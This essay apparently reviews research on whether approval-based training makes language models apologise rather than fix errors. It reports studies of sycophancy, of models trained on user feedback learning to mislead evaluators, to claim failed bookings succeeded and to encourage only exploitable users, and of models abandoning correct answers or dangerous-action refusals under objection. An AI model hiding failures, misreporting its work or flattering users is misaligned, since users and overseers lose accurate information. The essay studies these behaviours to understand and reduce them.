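Here *d* is the apology's score minus the correction's. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the apology, *d* is about 0.4, so training makes wrong replies like the apology more likely. Suppose a share *s* of raters check the contract and so prefer the correction, and a share *q* of the rest prefer the apology. Most raters then prefer the apology whenever (1 − *s*) × *q* is more than a half. If *q* is 75 per cent, most prefer the correction only if more than a third check the contract.

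A reply that apologised and gave the right answer would probably score higher than both. So approval training doesn't penalise real repair, but apologising is easy to learn and reading contracts correctly is hard. A model that can't read them correctly can still raise its score by apologising.

The choices between apologies in *Who's Sorry Now* have the same format as preference data. Training a model on them would teach it which apologies people like but nothing about correcting errors, since the corrections were identical.

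### What raters reward

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 per cent of questions.

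To test whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features. Anthropic's raters had already compared the replies in each pair. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

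The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower almost half the time. In the contract example, mentioning the two clauses should therefore raise the correct reply's score, but a wrong reply could cite clauses too.

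In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training of this kind also makes errors harder to catch. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because people checking programs had usually written two or three simple tests.

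| | Passages, specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong outputs people approved | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The generated programs became harder to read, and some were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

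Someone who misses an error in a first answer could easily miss one in the "corrected" answer. But a user who has just caught a mistake may read the next reply more carefully than Wen's evaluators did. The models those evaluators judged also had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's.

### When the user can't see the failure

The experiment closest to trust repair is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one task, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error.

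With training, the assistant stopped admitting the error. It claimed the booking had gone through, kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book, or cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

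When an assistant hides a failure, it has no trust to repair until the user discovers the problem. Hiding a failure is worse for the user than an empty apology, which at least reveals that something went wrong.

The experiment shows the effect of training on feedback that penalises bad news, but not whether real people give such feedback. Sen and Lee's participants thought better of a chatbot that corrected itself. But they were all told about the error, whereas a traveller who rates the conversation as soon as it ends doesn't know that the booking failed.

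In another task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. It learned to identify those users from how the conversation described them and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no change. A model could perhaps learn in the same way to offer evidence to users who check its work and reassurance to those who don't, in which case a careful auditor would see only the evidence.

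In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

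OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the account doesn't isolate user feedback as the cause.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. When a company uses approval both to train a model and to judge it, training can reward replies that win approval for a bad reason, and the release checks can then miss the problem. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

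### Apologies for errors that never happened

Models have continued to apologise for mistakes they didn't make. When AI Weirdness blamed ChatGPT for radish-planting advice it had never given, the chatbot apologised, attributed the error to a general rule about frost that suits tomatoes and beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured such behaviour on a larger scale. They asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for facts, explanations and advice. They then sent scripted objections, whether or not the answers were right, and collected 32,340 replies. Models apologised in 33 per cent of the replies, and in 59 per cent of those apologies they kept the original claim. One such reply was "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

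About 96 per cent of the initial factual answers were correct, so keeping them was usually right and only the apology was out of place. The paper doesn't give an apology rate for factual questions alone.

The figures imply that models apologised in about 39 per cent of the replies that changed the claim in some way and 30 per cent of those that kept it. These rates are close, so an apology is very weak evidence that a model has reconsidered. The user's tone made more difference, with models apologising after 22.5 per cent of mild objections and 42.4 per cent of strong ones.

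Sometimes the model does change its answer, and whether this helps depends on how often it was right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a simple rule. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the objection, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

An objection therefore raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9 per cent, below its break-even point of 93.2 per cent, so objections raised its accuracy. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6 per cent, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 per cent. Its accuracy seemed to fall by about one percentage point, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gain.

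The two very small models in Aamir (2026), *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, did much worse. They replaced about 42 per cent of their right answers with wrong ones and corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong answers. At those rates, objections raise accuracy only if the model was initially right less than a quarter of the time.

These experiments challenge answers whether they are right or wrong, whereas real users probably complain more often about wrong ones. If so, *a* is lower among the answers people complain about, and giving way does more good in ordinary use than these results suggest.

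Stronger models can still give way when users object. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false counter-claims turned 13 to 27.5 per cent of judgements from right to wrong, depending on the model. OpenAI's o3 reasoning model switched to the wrong answer in 18 per cent of trials. *SayDo* (2026) tested newer models on dangerous instructions for robots. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step, it acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but in 54 more it first declined and then gave way when the operator objected. OpenAI's GPT models did not give way in any of their 1,131 episodes with objections. The contrast between models suggests that current training methods don't make giving way inevitable, although refusing a dangerous action isn't the same as defending a fact.

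### Whether approval training is to blame

The habit may not start with approval training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Before any fine-tuning, the models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every fine-tuned version abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from, even when the two had been equally sure of them.

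This was already true after supervised fine-tuning, when the models had only imitated example replies. The next stage, training on preferences between replies, made the model in the Tülu 3 family give way less, while the one in the OLMo 2 family gave way more at every stage. Example conversations in which an assistant politely concedes might teach the habit, but Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. Their main results also come from models with seven or eight billion parameters giving one-letter answers.

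Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms increased during that training, and the rest persisted, although a reward model that strongly penalised them should have removed them. Training on approval may therefore preserve or strengthen a habit that models first learn by imitation. If a company wants to stop empty apologies, changing the ratings may not be enough if the example replies still contain them.

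### Whether an apology predicts the next action

Even a habitual apology could be useful if the model behaved better after giving it. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues studied this in *From Apology to Action* (2026) using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the copies had supposedly just played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

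| Model | Cooperated after betraying and apologising | Cooperated after mutual betrayal, with apology | Cooperated after mutual betrayal, without apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | Almost always apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

Apologies predicted different behaviour in different models. Claude's was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate, while Mistral's, after mutual betrayal, was a sign that it would betray again. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but they also apologised after nearly every betrayal, so their partner could have predicted their cooperation without reading the apology. Mistral also apologised every time it had cooperated and been betrayed. In the 30 such games where the players knew nothing of earlier rounds,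 both then betrayed each other.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 will keep its word after a failure at work, because the model could cooperate just by choosing to, and it can't stop misreading contracts that way. The researchers also didn't examine how each model was trained, so the differences between models can't be attributed to training on user approval.

### The step nobody has tested

The case against approval training relies on the inference that training on real people's ratings makes models apologize instead of correcting their mistakes. Most of the experiments concern flattery or persuasion, and none trained a model on real people's ratings of its replies after a failure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it, so it can't show whether the resulting apologies raise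 trust.

A direct test would start with one model and a large set of its own mistakes, each followed by a user's complaint. Two groups of raters would compare pairs of replies to each complaint. One group would see only the replies, and the other would also see whether each correction was right. The researchers would train separate copies of the model on each group's choices, leave other copies without this training, and test all of them on new mistakes. They would also include complaints about correct answers, to count how often the copies apologize for errors they didn't make.

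The main result would be how often a model's output includes a claim to have fixed a mistake, compared between successful and failed corrections. Suppose that before training the claim appears in 60 per cent of successful corrections and 20 per cent of failed ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. If training on unchecked ratings raises these figures to 95 and 80 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. The model would sound better, but users would learn less from the claim about whether the correction had worked. A second set of participants could then work with each version of the model, estimating its accuracy and deciding when to follow it.

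The researchers would have to train each version many times, because a single run can mislead. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding it only for solving them. The share of puzzles solved varied from 34 to 49 per cent between runs, but the share of failures that the model admitted varied from 26 to 90 per cent. In one test, ten runs continued from the same halfway point with only the random sampling changed, and their final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

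### Rewarding admissions

Feng's models had learned to report failures before the puzzle training began. Afterwards, half of them reported failures more often than before and half less often, so training that ignored admissions left their frequency largely to chance. This suggests that a developer who wants honest repair should reward it directly. A related experiment used a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". With a clear rule about when to use it, the models obeyed perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. Without a rule, use of the phrase ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

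In research published in December 2025, OpenAI tried rewarding models for honest confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. Admitting a shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. This removes the incentive to hide errors seen in the booking experiment, where the assistant lost its good rating by admitting its error. The trained models rarely misbehaved without confessing.

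*Split Personality Training* also describes self-report fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more likely to admit hidden objectives that other researchers had given them, which suggests that the habit can spread beyond the training cases. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in an add-on that developers switch off while the main model works, so that training the reporter can't make the main model worse at its job.

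False confessions matter as much as missed ones, because a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong and admits 90 per cent of its errors. If it also falsely confesses to errors in 20 per cent of its correct answers, only about one confession in five is true, and a user who rechecked every confessed answer would spend most of that time on answers that were correct. If the false confession rate is 2.5 per cent instead, about two confessions in three are true.

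An honest confession also does not correct the error, and the model's account of the cause may still be a guess. To encourage real repair, developers would have to reward the statement "I have fixed it" only when an independent check confirms the fix. They can check code by running the tests, but raters checking a contract need the relevant text and enough time to read it. Putting clauses 6 and 14 next to the two replies might be enough to get more than a third of raters to check.
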